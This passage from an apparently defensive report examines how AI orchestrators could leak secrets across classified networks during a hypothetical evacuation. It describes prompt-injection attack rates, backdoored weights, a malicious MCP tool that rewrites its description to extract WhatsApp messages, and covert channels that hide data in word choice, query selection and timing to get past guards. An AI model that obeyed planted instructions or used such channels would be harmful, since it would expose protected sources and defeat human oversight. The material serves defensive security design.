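The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost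 always succeed, so in some cases nearly everything an attacker tries evidently fails.

The militia's chances therefore depend on how many attempts it gets. It can post many notices, and a network that imports hundreds of documents a day will take them all in. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate against the older Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one strong attack and 33.6% for ten. But those attackers could generally see whether an attempt had worked and adjust the next one. The militia cannot see inside the Top Secret network, so it has to guess which orchestrator it is attacking, what instructions that orchestrator has and how it handled the last notice. Isolation probably makes the attack much harder, though none of these tests measured by how much.

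### Models, updates and tools are imports too

A model's weights also come from outside the network, and nobody can read them to check for hidden instructions. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers different behaviour. Ko and colleagues cite cases in which attackers put backdoored models on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. If the Top Secret orchestrator had a backdoor, a harmless-looking phrase in the shipping notice could trigger it, even if the notice contained no suspicious instruction.

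Comparing checksums does not reveal a backdoor. Staff can test the model on a machine that holds no secrets, but they are unlikely to try the phrase that triggers the backdoor. The controls on what leaves the network therefore have to work even if the model is compromised.

Every update repeats this risk. Ko and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker corrupts one organisation's training data and a second organisation installs an update based on it. The second organisation's content filter becomes more lenient, and neither organisation notices because each checks only its own results. Something similar could happen in the evacuation. Engineers might train the unclassified orchestrator on port reports that outsiders had altered, then copy the updated weights up to the other two networks, which no secrecy rule forbids. A supplier's updates to the safety classifiers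 inside the boundary are also imports, and a faulty update could stop a classifier from detecting misuse.

*Tool connectors*, the software that lets an orchestrator use a database, map or messaging system, are easier to inspect than weights but change more often. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that MCP spread faster than its security developed. The protocol does not require a connector to check who is using it, and it has no way to keep one task's data separate from another's. A government therefore cannot rely on MCP to separate classification levels.

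A connector can also change after someone has approved it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an AI system to two tools, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious tool had a harmless description when the user installed it, then changed it after its second use. The new description caused the AI system to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages, even though the malicious tool itself had no access to WhatsApp.

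On an isolated network, a connector's supplier cannot make this switch remotely. A tool could still arrive with the change built in, so reviewers need to read its code as well as its description.

The NSA recommends grouping tools by the classification of the data they handle, running connectors locally when the data is private, and filtering outgoing connections. It also recommends logging every use of a tool and treating each result as untrusted, even from an approved tool. For the evacuation, the analysts' map tool would run inside the Top Secret network and serve only that network. The orchestrator would treat the tool's results as data and would not follow any instructions in them.

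### Why copies of one model fail together

The three orchestrators started as copies of one commercial model. Copies with the same weights respond similarly to the same text, so a malicious instruction that works on the unclassified orchestrator is likely to work on the Top Secret one. The militia can rehearse the attack on a public version of the model without access to a government network. If the model were Beam, the militia could download the weights and practise on its own computers, where nobody would notice the attempts. Defenders can test their own copy in the same way, but an attacker needs only one weakness that they missed.

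Shared flaws also make it less useful to have one copy check another's work. Suppose one model writes the summary, another checks it for planted instructions, and each fails on 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25% of attacks. If they are copies of the same model and always fail together, both fail on 5%. The true figure for copies would probably be between the two, because they have different instructions and tools, which made a large difference to Opus 4.6.

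Using different models reduces the overlap in which attacks work. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a Chinese model, but on none of the closed models in the competition. It chose these attacks because they didn't transfer, so they show that some attacks fail to transfer but not how many. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar mix of operating systems and software in large cross-domain solutions, so that one flaw does not defeat every layer.

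Each additional model must be installed, tested and accredited separately. A different model can also be worse. Replacing a model that failed 1% of the time with one that failed 40% of the time would make the network less safe, even if their failures were completely independent. It makes more sense to keep the strongest model as the orchestrator and use a different strong model to check its outgoing summaries.

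### A query sent down is also an export

The Top Secret orchestrator may need data that nobody has copied up to its network, such as the number of tugs available on the night of the 13th. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow it to read unclassified data but not to write to a lower level. To read from a lower network, however, it must first send a request, which counts as writing to that network.

A query from a higher network can itself reveal sensitive information. If the orchestrator asks an unclassified port database about one port on one night, anyone who reads the database's logs will see that someone on a more secret network is interested in both. A shipping agent with access to the logs could guess that the government expects trouble. The NSA mentions a weather connector that someone installs without restrictions and later uses with sensitive information about a location. If the analysts'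 orchestrator asked that connector for conditions at the port on the 14th, the request would reveal the place and the date.

A person can make the same mistake. When an analyst uses an access solution to search an unclassified network from a Top Secret computer, the search terms pass to the unclassified network. An orchestrator is riskier because it may send hundreds of queries in the time a person takes to send one, and may add background from the intercept to get a better answer.

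Individually harmless facts can also reveal something sensitive when combined, a problem called *aggregation*. Ko and colleagues imagine a contractor asking one company system for the highest salary in a department and another for the name of its best-paid employee. Each answer looks acceptable, but together they reveal a person's exact salary. The orchestrator's questions carry the same risk. Separate queries about tugs, tides and hospital beds could together reveal an evacuation under threat, and a filter that checks each query separately would pass all three.

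A simple calculation shows how much a query gives away. Suppose an observer thinks the government might be interested in any of N ports, all equally likely. A query that covers k of them, including the real one, reveals

log₂(N/k) bits

of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 64 possible ports, naming one reveals 6 bits, which is enough to identify it. Asking about a region with 16 ports reveals 2 bits, and asking about all 64 reveals nothing about which port matters.

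There are three main ways to reduce what queries reveal. The comparison here follows from how they work and does not rest on tests.

| Method | What an observer can still learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole dataset up on a fixed schedule | That the government collects this dataset | Storage and transfer; copies go out of date; more outside text to check |
| Send broad queries | The region, and the port if the groups change | Larger answers, most of which the analysts do not need |
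| Use pre-approved query forms | Whatever the orchestrator enters in the form, and when | Staff must write and approve the forms; no new kinds of question |

Copying everything protects the secret best, and it is the only option if the link can't carry data downward. But it also brings in more documents that could contain planted instructions, since a full copy includes every notice on the site, including the militia's, when a targeted query might return just one. Restricting the data to fixed fields reduces this risk for timetables and ship positions, but not for news reports or emails.

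Broad queries can still reveal the port of interest if they overlap. If the orchestrator requests data on 16 ports on Monday and a different group of 16 on Tuesday, and only one port is in both groups, an observer can identify it. The orchestrator should use the same groups every time.

Under New Zealand's export rules, read strictly, a designated person would have to authorise every query from the Top Secret network. Nobody could do this properly for hundreds of queries a day, but someone could approve a form once and let software check that each query fits it. The check stops the orchestrator from adding a sentence about the intercept, but the query still reveals the port's name if the form has a space for it.

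A form can also give an attacker the return path that the shipping notice needed. An orchestrator controlled by planted text could send a signal through its choice of which port to ask about. With 64 ports to choose from, a single query can convey any one of 64 messages, which is more than enough to tell someone watching the database on which of 16 days the government expects an attack. EchoLeak worked on the same principle, sending stolen details out inside a request for an image.

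Sending the form for every port at fixed times removes the signal, because the orchestrator no longer chooses which port to ask about or when. In the evacuation, the tide tables, berth timetable and ship positions are small enough to copy up in full every hour. The orchestrator could use scheduled forms for information that changes faster, such as which tugs are free. Any other question would have to go through the release gate, like any other text leaving the Top Secret network.

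## What can a cross-domain guard check, and what can it miss?

Every summary sent from the Top Secret network to the Secret planners has to pass through a guard, which inspects it and allows or blocks it. Governments used guards long before language models existed, and most of a guard's checks concern the form of a message, such as its file type or label. Guards do these checks well, but an AI orchestrator mostly produces text, and guards are much worse at judging whether text reveals a secret.

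### One summary, step by step

Suppose the Top Secret orchestrator drafts a summary that tells the planners to clear the port by the end of the 13th and names the militia commander. An analyst deletes the name in a word processor and saves the file. But the program was tracking changes, so the file still contains the name.

The steps below combine the functions that the Australian Signals Directorate describes with those in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST. The order varies between guards, and in some organisations a person approves the release before the message reaches the guard.

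1. The guard authenticates the sender. Software accounts need authorisation just as people do, so the orchestrator has its own account. This stops an unknown program from exporting anything and lets investigators trace a bad message to its source. It does not stop an orchestrator that has obeyed a planted instruction, because its credentials are still valid.
2. The guard performs a *protocol break*. It ends the incoming network connection, takes out the contents and starts a new connection on the other side, so none of the original network traffic passes through. This blocks attacks on the way networks handle connections, as well as data hidden in the parts of a message that only network equipment reads.
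3. The guard checks the file type. Anyone can rename a file, so the guard compares the contents with the specification for that format. This catches a database disguised as a text document. The guard also opens any files embedded in the document and rejects layers too deep for its tools to inspect. It has to decrypt or block encrypted content, because it can't inspect it.
4. The guard takes the file apart, discards anything the format does not allow and builds a clean copy. This is known as *content disarm and reconstruction*. Tracked changes are a legitimate part of a word-processor file, so they could survive. If the guard also converts the file to plain text, which has no place for tracked changes, the commander's name disappears. The visible words stay the same.
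5. The guard validates the message against a *schema*, an exact description of which fields a message may contain, how long they may be and which values they may hold. This catches an extra field or a deadline that is not a date. It does not catch a wrong date in the right format. For a paragraph of prose, the schema can do little more than limit the length and the characters.
6. The guard compares the label with the destination. A message labelled Top Secret can't go to a Secret network, so this catches an analyst who attaches the original report by mistake. The guard can also check that nobody has altered the label, but not whether the person who chose it was right.
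7. The guard searches for forbidden words, such as code names and the names of intelligence targets. This would catch the commander's name if it were still in the file, but not "a senior militia figure". It could also block a harmless message about a ferry captain with the same surname. The list itself reveals what the government wants to hide, so it has to stay on the high side.
8. The guard applies limits to the size, number and timing of messages. These catch an orchestrator that suddenly exports thousands of files, but the date of an attack is short enough to fit within any useful limit.
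9. The message crosses a data diode, often a light source on one side and a sensor on the other. No acknowledgement can return along that path, so the sending side can't tell from the diode whether the message arrived.
10. The guard records what each filter did and why. The record does not prevent a leak, but it helps investigators discover one and work out how far it went. Like the orchestrator's logs, these records stay on the Top Secret network.

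In this case, only the conversion to plain text and the word search could have caught the commander's name. The diode would not have helped, because it controls only the direction in which data travels, and a downward diode would pass the full intercept as well as the summary.

Traffic moving to a higher classification level needs a different arrangement of filters, with more attention to malicious software. NIST considers converting data to a standard format one of the most effective ways to stop attacks, and this conversion would remove malicious code from an imported shipping notice. But an instruction planted in the notice would survive the conversion, because it consists of ordinary words.

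### Blocking by default

*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a presentation for the US Department of Defense (Adam, 2024), compares a guard with a firewall. A firewall usually joins networks at the same level and blocks traffic that would otherwise pass, while a guard joins networks at different levels and allows traffic that is normally blocked.

A filter that blocks known threats only stops those that someone foresaw, whereas a guard blocks everything that no rule allows, so a new file format can't pass until an administrator approves it. The guard also blocks useful messages that the rules don't cover. If the orchestrator adds a map to its summary and the rules allow only text, the planners do not get the map.

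Guards should also block data when something breaks. The Australian Signals Directorate wants every data channel to "fail secure", so that a crashed filter closes the path. NIST lets an organisation choose whether to block the data, strip or modify it, or quarantine it. Quarantine would suit the evacuation best, provided that someone checks it often enough to find a blocked warning before the 15th.

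These filters can't check a message that bypasses them. Designers can reduce this risk by connecting each filter's output only to the next filter, so they don't have to rely on a control program to call every filter in turn. They can also separate the filters, so that an attacker who takes over one can't use it to send data straight to the low side.

People can still create a bypass by turning filters off. NIST allows privileged administrators to turn them on and off under conditions that the organisation sets, because different types of data need different checks. An orchestrator should never hold those privileges, because a planted instruction could then make it approve a new file type and export the intercept in that format. As an ordinary sender, it can submit a bad message but can't change the guard's rules.

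Other bypasses avoid the guard entirely. An analyst might copy the summary to a USB stick because the guard keeps rejecting it, or type it into the wrong window of an access solution. The guard also depends on supporting systems, such as those that keep time, verify accounts and store audit records. An attacker who compromises one of these may be able to weaken the guard without attacking it directly.

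### How the United States approves a guard

NIST covers these checks in control AC-4, *Information Flow Enforcement*. Its enhancements are numbered 1 to 32, and those from 3 onward mainly address cross-domain products. They include most of the steps above, from one-way hardware to records of filtering decisions.

AC-4 leaves each organisation to decide details such as which filters to use, what information to look for and when a person must review a transfer, so two agencies could both comply with it and run very different guards. Organisations should define filters wherever software can make the decision. Where it can't, as is clearly the case with a prose summary of an intercept, AC-4 allows human review to replace or supplement the filters.

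AC-4 also allows flow rules to change with circumstances, for example when a mission becomes more urgent or a new threat appears. In the evacuation, the government could decide in advance to allow more frequent warnings once the port is in danger. Having an administrator rewrite the rules on the night of the 12th would be much riskier.

The Department of Defense (DoD) requires its components to meet cross-domain needs with products from an approved baseline list, and to weigh the need for each information flow against the risk to every system it affects. According to Adam, approval has four phases:

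1. The organisation confirms that it needs a cross-domain connection and decides whether to buy a product, modify one or build its own.
2. It designs the configuration and the rules for the data. A laboratory tests the product if it is new or has changed.
3. Staff install the guard, test it on site and assess the risk of the system as they have actually set it up.
4. Inspectors check compliance, staff install patches, and the organisation renews the accreditation every year.

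Building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so the evacuation would have to use an existing one, perhaps with new rules. Top Secret networks that carry compartmented intelligence may follow a different approval process.

An existing guard still needs a new assessment for a new use. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that accepting the risk of one use does not mean accepting the risk of another, even with the same components. A guard that has safely carried ship positions for ten years may be poor at checking paragraphs written by an AI orchestrator.

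The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the security requirements for US guards through a programme called Raise the Bar. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* states that the programme applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and to those sold for export. Adam reports that the agency updates the requirements every year for new threats and technologies.

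The agency distributes the detailed requirements through government networks, so public accounts are incomplete. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, one of the main requirements is to use hardware that enforces one-way transfer for any traffic to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet. Owl sells such hardware, so it has an interest in the rule, but AC-4 includes a similar measure.

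US officials are also pushing organisations to replace their own guards with shared services, which Adam says should reduce long-term costs and security burdens. The Australian Signals Directorate is more cautious because a shared guard connects more networks, which gives attackers more ways in, and must keep many flows separate. A shared service is still probably the only practical choice for a short evacuation.

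### The British approach

In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (May 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises designers to understand and reduce the risks along the whole data flow, with less emphasis on the guard itself. It rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find unknown flaws and combine several of them.

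Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes a cross-domain architecture as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust. The NCSC's reasons for the new guidance include the use of AI to discover weaknesses.

For new end-to-end systems, the NCSC has replaced its previous principles with six design principles, according to *Cyber security* (2026), a review of regulation by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The previous set had 13, each describing how a cross-domain solution should protect against one type of attack (UKAuthority, *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*). The NCSC will keep using the old principles in its assurance work for some time, so suppliers may have to deal with both sets. It has also promised template designs for secure transfers.

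The pipeline view suits AI orchestrators because much of what makes a summary safe or unsafe happens before it reaches the guard. In the evacuation, the pipeline would start with the choice of which reports the orchestrator may read for the task. It would end when the Secret orchestrator reads the summary as data, without obeying any instructions in it. The guard is one part of this pipeline, and even an excellent guard can't make up for an orchestrator that put the commander's name in every draft.

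### Why free text is harder than a fixed message

Militaries already send many fixed-format messages through guards, and some of these pass from machine to machine. A ship's position report might have fields for the ship, time, latitude and longitude, and software can check every field. A latitude of 95 degrees, for instance, is wrong because latitude stops at 90.

A paragraph has no such structure. The following sentences all fit the same schema, which allows up to 200 ordinary characters:

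- "Clear the port by the end of the 13th."
- "Clear the port by the end of the 13th, before the attack."
- "Clear the port by the end of the 13th. The commander was clear about the date."

The planners can have the first sentence. The second reveals more, and whether they may have it depends on what the releasing official has decided. From the third, they could infer that the government has heard the commander speak. A guard could block messages containing the word "commander", but that would also block messages about the commander of the naval escort.

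NIST notes in its definition of unstructured data, which includes written text, that the form of such data does not make it easy to write rules about the classification of what it conveys. Adding rules helps up to a point, but a list long enough to catch every way of referring to an intercepted call would also block a large share of ordinary messages, and the planners would look for a way around the guard.

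Fixed fields can still be revealing. If a form gives the 13th as the deadline for clearing the port, the planners can infer that something may happen soon afterwards. The advantage of a form is that an official can consider each permitted value in advance, which nobody can do for every possible paragraph.

### How much a message can hide

Free text also creates more room for a covert channel, which hides a secret in a harmless-looking message. This matters most if the orchestrator is compromised, perhaps by a planted instruction or a backdoor, and someone with access to the Secret network knows what to look for. An uncompromised orchestrator might reveal a secret by mistake, but it would not hide one deliberately.

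A message that can take M different forms carries at most log₂ M bits. Suppose the warning to the planners is a form with five fields: port, day, time of day, reliability and recommended action. If each field has eight options, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible forms, and one form carries at most

log₂(8⁵) = 5 × 3 = 15 bits.

The fifteen bits include the warning itself, but that is still a lot for a short secret. Four bits can identify one of 16 days and the other 11 can identify one of 2,048 people, so one form could in theory convey both the date of the attack and the name of the commander. But its visible contents would probably be nonsense, such as an order to clear the wrong port. If the facts determine four of the fields and the fifth has two reasonable values, the orchestrator can misuse only 1 bit.

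Now suppose the orchestrator writes a paragraph instead, with 50 places where it can freely choose between two equally good wordings, such as "must" and "has to". There are 2⁵⁰ versions of this paragraph, or about a million billion, and they all give the same warning. The choice between them can carry

log₂(2⁵⁰) = 50 bits

in addition to the warning. Language models can hide information in text that looks ordinary. No forbidden-word search would notice, because every version contains only permitted words, and checking the facts would not help because they are all correct.

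A guard can limit how quickly information leaks. To export the full text of the intercept, which is 1,000 characters or 8,000 bits uncompressed, the orchestrator would need 160 such paragraphs, or 8,000 forms with 1 spare bit each. If the guard allows 20 messages a day, the paragraphs would take 8 days. The forms would take 400 days, and the evacuation would be over long before then.

The same limit hardly protects the date. Identifying one of 16 days takes four forms, or a small part of one paragraph. Size and rate limits therefore protect large collections of documents much better than they protect a few valuable facts.

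A message's sending time can also carry information. If the orchestrator can send a form in any of 16 minutes, its choice of minute adds 4 bits. As with queries, fixed sending times would remove this channel, but the guard would also need to fix the number and order of messages.

Guards can reduce the choices in a file by converting it to a standard format. Similarly, a different model that has never seen the intercept could reword each paragraph of prose. That would probably disrupt much of the hidden message, but it could also change "by the 13th" to "on the 13th", so someone would have to check the meaning again. Replacing the paragraph with a form is simpler if the form can hold what the planners need.

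The Australian Signals Directorate advises that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in valid data, so a guard that handles complex data can reduce the capacity of covert channels but is unlikely to eliminate the risk. The Directorate adds that forbidden-word filters alone will not stop someone who is deliberately trying to get data out.

### AI models as content filters

A language model could usefully supplement the word search because it can take account of meaning. "He told his deputy on the phone that it would be the 14th" contains no name or code word, but a model could recognise that it describes an intercepted call. It could also distinguish a ferry captain from a militia commander with the same surname, which would reduce false alarms.

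To recognise a paraphrase of the intercept, the model would need the intercept or a description of what to protect. The filter would then hold Top Secret information, so it would have to run on the high side of the diode. A general-purpose filter without this information could still flag phrases that suggest an intelligence source, but it could not tell that a particular date was sensitive.

AI filters have high error rates by the standards of a guard. The closest measurements come from laboratory tests of office tasks and document retrieval. Gupta and colleagues tested a checking program that stopped roughly three-quarters of inappropriate disclosures but also blocked about a fifth of the necessary facts. The confidentiality filters described in *Protection Is Not One Event* caught a similar share of what they should have when users asked indirectly. Neither test used classified reports,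 and a model tuned for one type of message might do better.

A filter that stops three-quarters of leaks is valuable if the alternative is to stop none, but it is not enough on its own. If ten summaries each contain a leak and the filter has an independent 75% chance of catching each one, it has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of catching all ten.

False alarms add to the problem because most summaries will be harmless. Suppose the orchestrator sends 200 summaries a day and two of them contain a leak. A filter that catches 75% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless summaries would raise about 11 alarms a day, and only one or two would be real. Staff could check 11 summaries a day, but they would soon learn that most alarms are false.

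A guard that uses a model is harder to accredit than one that uses a word search. A tester can read the word search's rule and confirm that it blocks every message containing a given string of characters. A model has no such rule to read, so the tester has to try examples and estimate how often it fails.

The number of examples needed is large. If a filter misses a fraction p of leaks, the chance that it misses none of n independent test leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires about

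n = 3/p

test leaks without a single miss. Showing that a filter misses fewer than one leak in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests. For one in 100,000, it would take about 300,000. Somebody would have to write all these leaks and make them resemble what the orchestrator might really produce.

Even a perfect score would apply only to leaks like those in the test. An attacker looks for wording that the testers did not think of, and may find it by practising on a copy of the model. Turning off the randomness in the model's answers would ensure that the same message always gets the same result, but a slightly different message could still get the opposite one.

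A filter that uses a model is also harder to retest after an update. Adam describes a type of laboratory test that covers everything that has changed in a guard since the last test. With ordinary software, engineers can often identify which functions a change affects, but new weights can change a model's answer to any message, so testers would have to repeat the whole assessment. The filter would need frequent updates to keep up with the orchestrator it checks, and the cost of reassessing it each time may exceed the benefit.

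The filter also reads text that an attacker may control. Like any model that checks the orchestrator's work, it should not be a copy of the orchestrator's model. NIST recommends redundant and independent filters for each type of data.

These problems make an AI model a poor replacement for the fixed checks but a reasonable addition to them. The guard could run the model after its other filters and let it hold a message for review, but not release one or override a block. If the model misses a leak, the other checks still apply. If it wrongly holds the deadline for the port, the government would need a reviewer on duty to release it before the 13th.

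## How is a secret report turned into a summary fit for a lower level?

A guard can check a summary's form, but someone must first write one that protects the source and still helps the reader. Intelligence services did this by hand long before they had AI, and their rules would apply to an orchestrator's drafts too. The work involves rewriting the report and deciding what classification the new text needs.

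### Tearlines

US intelligence agencies call this kind of summary a *tearline*. The name comes from paper reports, when a reader could tear off the part below a printed line and pass it on. The rules are in ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive from 2012 also known as ICD 209. (ODNI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates the US intelligence agencies.)

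A tearline gives the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational details. It has fewer restrictions on who may receive it than the original and, where possible, a lower classification. Its facts and judgments must be consistent with those in the original.

Agencies generally have to issue threat reports with a tearline attached. If a recipient needs something the tearline leaves out, they can ask the agency that wrote the report (the originator), which normally has up to seven days to respond, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the United States or its people. ODNI also wants tearlines about imminent threats ready "immediately upon recognition of the threat", so the analysts in the evacuation should start writing as soon as they understand the call.

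A requester may propose wording, but only the originator can approve it. The Top Secret orchestrator could also propose wording, and the agency that intercepted the call would still decide what to release. An originator that refuses a request has to give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. For some terrorism threats that involve several agencies' sources, the National Counterterrorism Center can call a meeting to agree on the wording and who receives it.

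### How a new sentence gets its level

Only designated officials can make an *original* classification decision, which is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Anyone who later reuses the information in a new document applies that existing decision to it, which is called *derivative classification*. A paraphrase of the intercept is therefore as secret as the intercept. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, explains that even a few sentences based on a Top Secret passage make an otherwise Secret summary Top Secret.

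Derivative classifiers often work from a *security classification guide*, which lists the facts about a programme or subject and the level of each. A guide for the evacuation might contain these entries:

| Fact | Level |
|---|---|
| The government is evacuating its citizens by sea | Unclassified |
| The expected date of an attack on the port | Secret |
| The government intercepts the militia's calls | Top Secret |
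| Whose calls it intercepts | Top Secret, in a compartment |

With this guide, an analyst could put the date in a Secret summary without asking anyone to downgrade it, because the official who approved the guide has already decided the date's level. The summary would still have to pass the release gate. Without the guide, the date would be treated as Top Secret because it appears only in a Top Secret passage. A good guide lets officials make part of the release decision before there is a crisis.

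Many classification guides are poor. In AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*, Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, complains that guides are usually on paper, so people writing a new one can't compare it with others. Some are so ambiguous that the same document could be unclassified or Top Secret. An orchestrator would have to guess, and it shouldn't always choose Top Secret, because ODNI's *ICD 710* requires originators to use the lowest appropriate classification.

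### The intercept, rewritten

Suppose the Top Secret report on the call reads:

> On the evening of the 8th, we intercepted a call in which the militia commander told a deputy that the attack on the port would come on the 14th. It will start at 05:40, "before the fishermen are up", with mortars on the hill above the fish market. The commander had used the same phone to announce two earlier attacks, and both took place, one of them two days late.

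An inexperienced writer, or an orchestrator told only to remove the source, might produce this:

> A militia source reports that the attack will start from the hill above the fish market at 05:40 on the 14th, before the fishermen are up. The source correctly predicted two earlier attacks.

The summary does not mention the commander, the phone or an intercept, so it would pass a search for forbidden words. But if it reached the militia, the commander would recognise the phrase about the fishermen. The other details would also help the militia find the leak. If 60 members know the day of the attack but only two know the exact minute, giving the minute cuts the suspects from 60 to two.

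A sound summary might read:

> Expect an attack on the port on or soon after the 14th. All ships should leave by the end of the 13th, local time, and then stay at least 10 kilometres away. The information is credible, but the date could change.

| Detail | Poor summary | Sound summary | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's phrase | Repeats it | Leaves it out | The commander would recognise it |
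| Time of attack | 05:40 on the 14th | "On or soon after the 14th" | Far fewer people know the minute than the day |
| Position of the mortars | Names the hill | Gives a safe distance | The planners need to keep ships out of range |
| Earlier predictions | Mentions two attacks | "Credible" | The militia could list everyone who knew about both |
| Earlier delay | Leaves it out | "The date could change" | The planners need to know how firm the date is |
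| Deadline | Leaves the planners to work it out | States it, in local time | The planners can act on it immediately |

Most of these changes replace a fact with what the planners should do about it, which can leave out details that other readers need. A naval escort might want to know about the hill so that it can fire back, and a safe distance does not help with that. If a satellite photograph also showed the mortars and was less sensitive than the call, the analysts could use it as the basis for naming the hill.

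The planners' response can also reveal information, however carefully the summary is written, because the militia can see that the last ship leaves on the 13th instead of the 16th. Bringing several sailings forward over a few days would make the change less obvious.

### Ten harmless summaries

A summary that is safe on its own may not be safe alongside earlier ones. Suppose the militia has 1,000 members who could be the source, and each summary contains a detail that only half of them could have known. A reviewer who sees one summary would probably approve it, because it leaves 500 suspects. If the details are unrelated to each other, the number left after n summaries is about

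1,000/2ⁿ.

After ten summaries, this is 1,000/1,024, or about one person.

Classification rules have long covered this problem of aggregation. A US patent, *Document automated classification/declassification system*, notes that some documents are classified because they contain several technical values together, even though no single value is classified. A classification guide can list such combinations if someone foresees them, but nobody can list every combination of facts in a stream of summaries.

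Language models make it easier to combine facts. In a post on a Canisius University blog, the author gave ChatGPT descriptions of two invented creatures, Omigars and Drevils. ChatGPT inferred that Omigars might dislike the Drevils' barking, which neither description stated. The example is trivial, but the Secret orchestrator could combine ten summaries in the same way, including ten that no planner would read together.

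A Top Secret model could check a Secret model's answers, but according to the same source, a reply that an answer contains Top Secret information would itself reveal that fact to the Secret side. Checks for aggregation therefore need to take place on the high side, before each release.

To make this check, a reviewer needs a *release history*. For each summary, it should record the exact text, the time of release, the recipients and the reports behind it. It should also include other agencies' releases that use the same source, since the militia could combine those too. Because the history links every summary to its source, it has to stay classified at the highest level of anything it mentions. A Top Secret orchestrator could search it and list what a reader might infer by combining the new draft with earlier summaries. This would be a good use of AI because no reviewer can remember hundreds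 of summaries, but the orchestrator could still miss something a reader could infer.

### How well AI rewrites sensitive text

The closest public evidence comes from medical, legal and other personal documents, where a summary must hide whom the text is about but stay useful. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) tested six language models on such documents in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* They tried both instructing the models to protect privacy and training them to do it. The models' summaries frequently leaked identifying details, while summaries that people had written to protect privacy did much better. Newer models may leak less, but the study is a reason not to assume that a fluent summary is safe.

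Removing names and other obvious identifiers is not enough. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes a test that links a sanitised record to its original and checks, claim by claim, how much of the original a reader could infer. After leading tools had removed the personal identifiers, a reader could still infer 74% of the information. That figure would not necessarily be bad for a tearline, which is supposed to keep most of the useful content, but a tearline fails if the remaining details point to the source, as the time and the hill did in the poor summary.

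AI sanitises documents much better when someone tells it exactly what to change. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who searches a collection for rare phrases from a sanitised document to find the original. It tests Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by having it rewrite documents from two collections and measuring how many phrases still point to a single original.

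| Instruction to the model | Phrases that still identified the original on their own | Phrases that still did so alone or in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the document | 60% and 49% | 70% and 55% |
| Rewrite a list of rare phrases | 0.1% and 1% | 43% and 35% |
| Rewrite a list that also covers rare combinations of up to three phrases | 0.2% in both | 0.2% and 0.3% |

The second row shows aggregation within a single document. The model had changed almost every phrase that was revealing by itself, but many of the remaining phrases still identified the original when the attacker combined them.

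The militia cannot search the Top Secret network, but the commander remembers the call and can compare a leaked summary with it. The orchestrator should therefore get a list of the details and combinations of details to hide, instead of a general instruction to sanitise the report. Someone has to make that list, which is as secret as the report.

### Safe to release and wrong

Rewriting can also change the meaning. In the same experiment, the researchers scored how closely each rewritten document matched the original's meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. On one measure, the most protective method scored 0.96 in one collection, almost the same as ordinary rewriting, but 0.73 in the other, where ordinary rewriting scored 0.99. Such scores are poor at detecting small but important errors. Changing "by the 13th" to "after the 13th" would barely affect the score but would send the ships into the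 attack.

A missing time zone could cause the same disaster. Suppose the port is eight hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which military planners often use. If the summary drops "local time" and the planners read the deadline in UTC, they will take the end of the 13th to be 08:00 on the 14th at the port. The attack would have started more than two hours before that. A reviewer looking only for secrets might not notice the omission.

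An omitted doubt is harder to notice. The poor summary left out the two-day delay in an earlier attack. If nothing happens on the 14th, the planners might decide the warning was false and send a ship back on the 15th.

The planners can't catch these errors because they are not allowed to see the original. Someone on the Top Secret network has to compare the summary with the report, separately from searching it for secrets. They could give a second model only the summary and ask it the planners' main questions, such as the latest safe departure time at the port and how certain the date is. The analysts could then compare its answers with the report.

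Facts can also change after release. ODNI requires agencies to tell recipients promptly when their view of a source's credibility changes. In the evacuation, the commander might call again to postpone the attack to the 17th. A correction sent within minutes of that call could show that the government is still listening. The correction can wait a while, because the ships can safely keep to the old deadline in the meantime. If the commander brings the attack forward to the 12th, the planners need the correction immediately, whatever it reveals.

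### How well AI assigns a classification

Gelbard and Hamilton tested whether models could tell a document's classification level from its text, using *DISC*, a public dataset of formerly classified US government documents. They reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (September 2025), written for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. DeBERTa, a type of language model that sorts text instead of writing it, performed best and correctly identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents.

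Its *macro F1* score was 0.75. For each level, F1 combines precision P, the share of documents given that level that really belong there, and recall R, the share of that level's documents that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. This is fairer than simple accuracy, because if 95% of documents were Secret, a model could reach 95% accuracy by labelling every document Secret and missing all the Top Secret ones.

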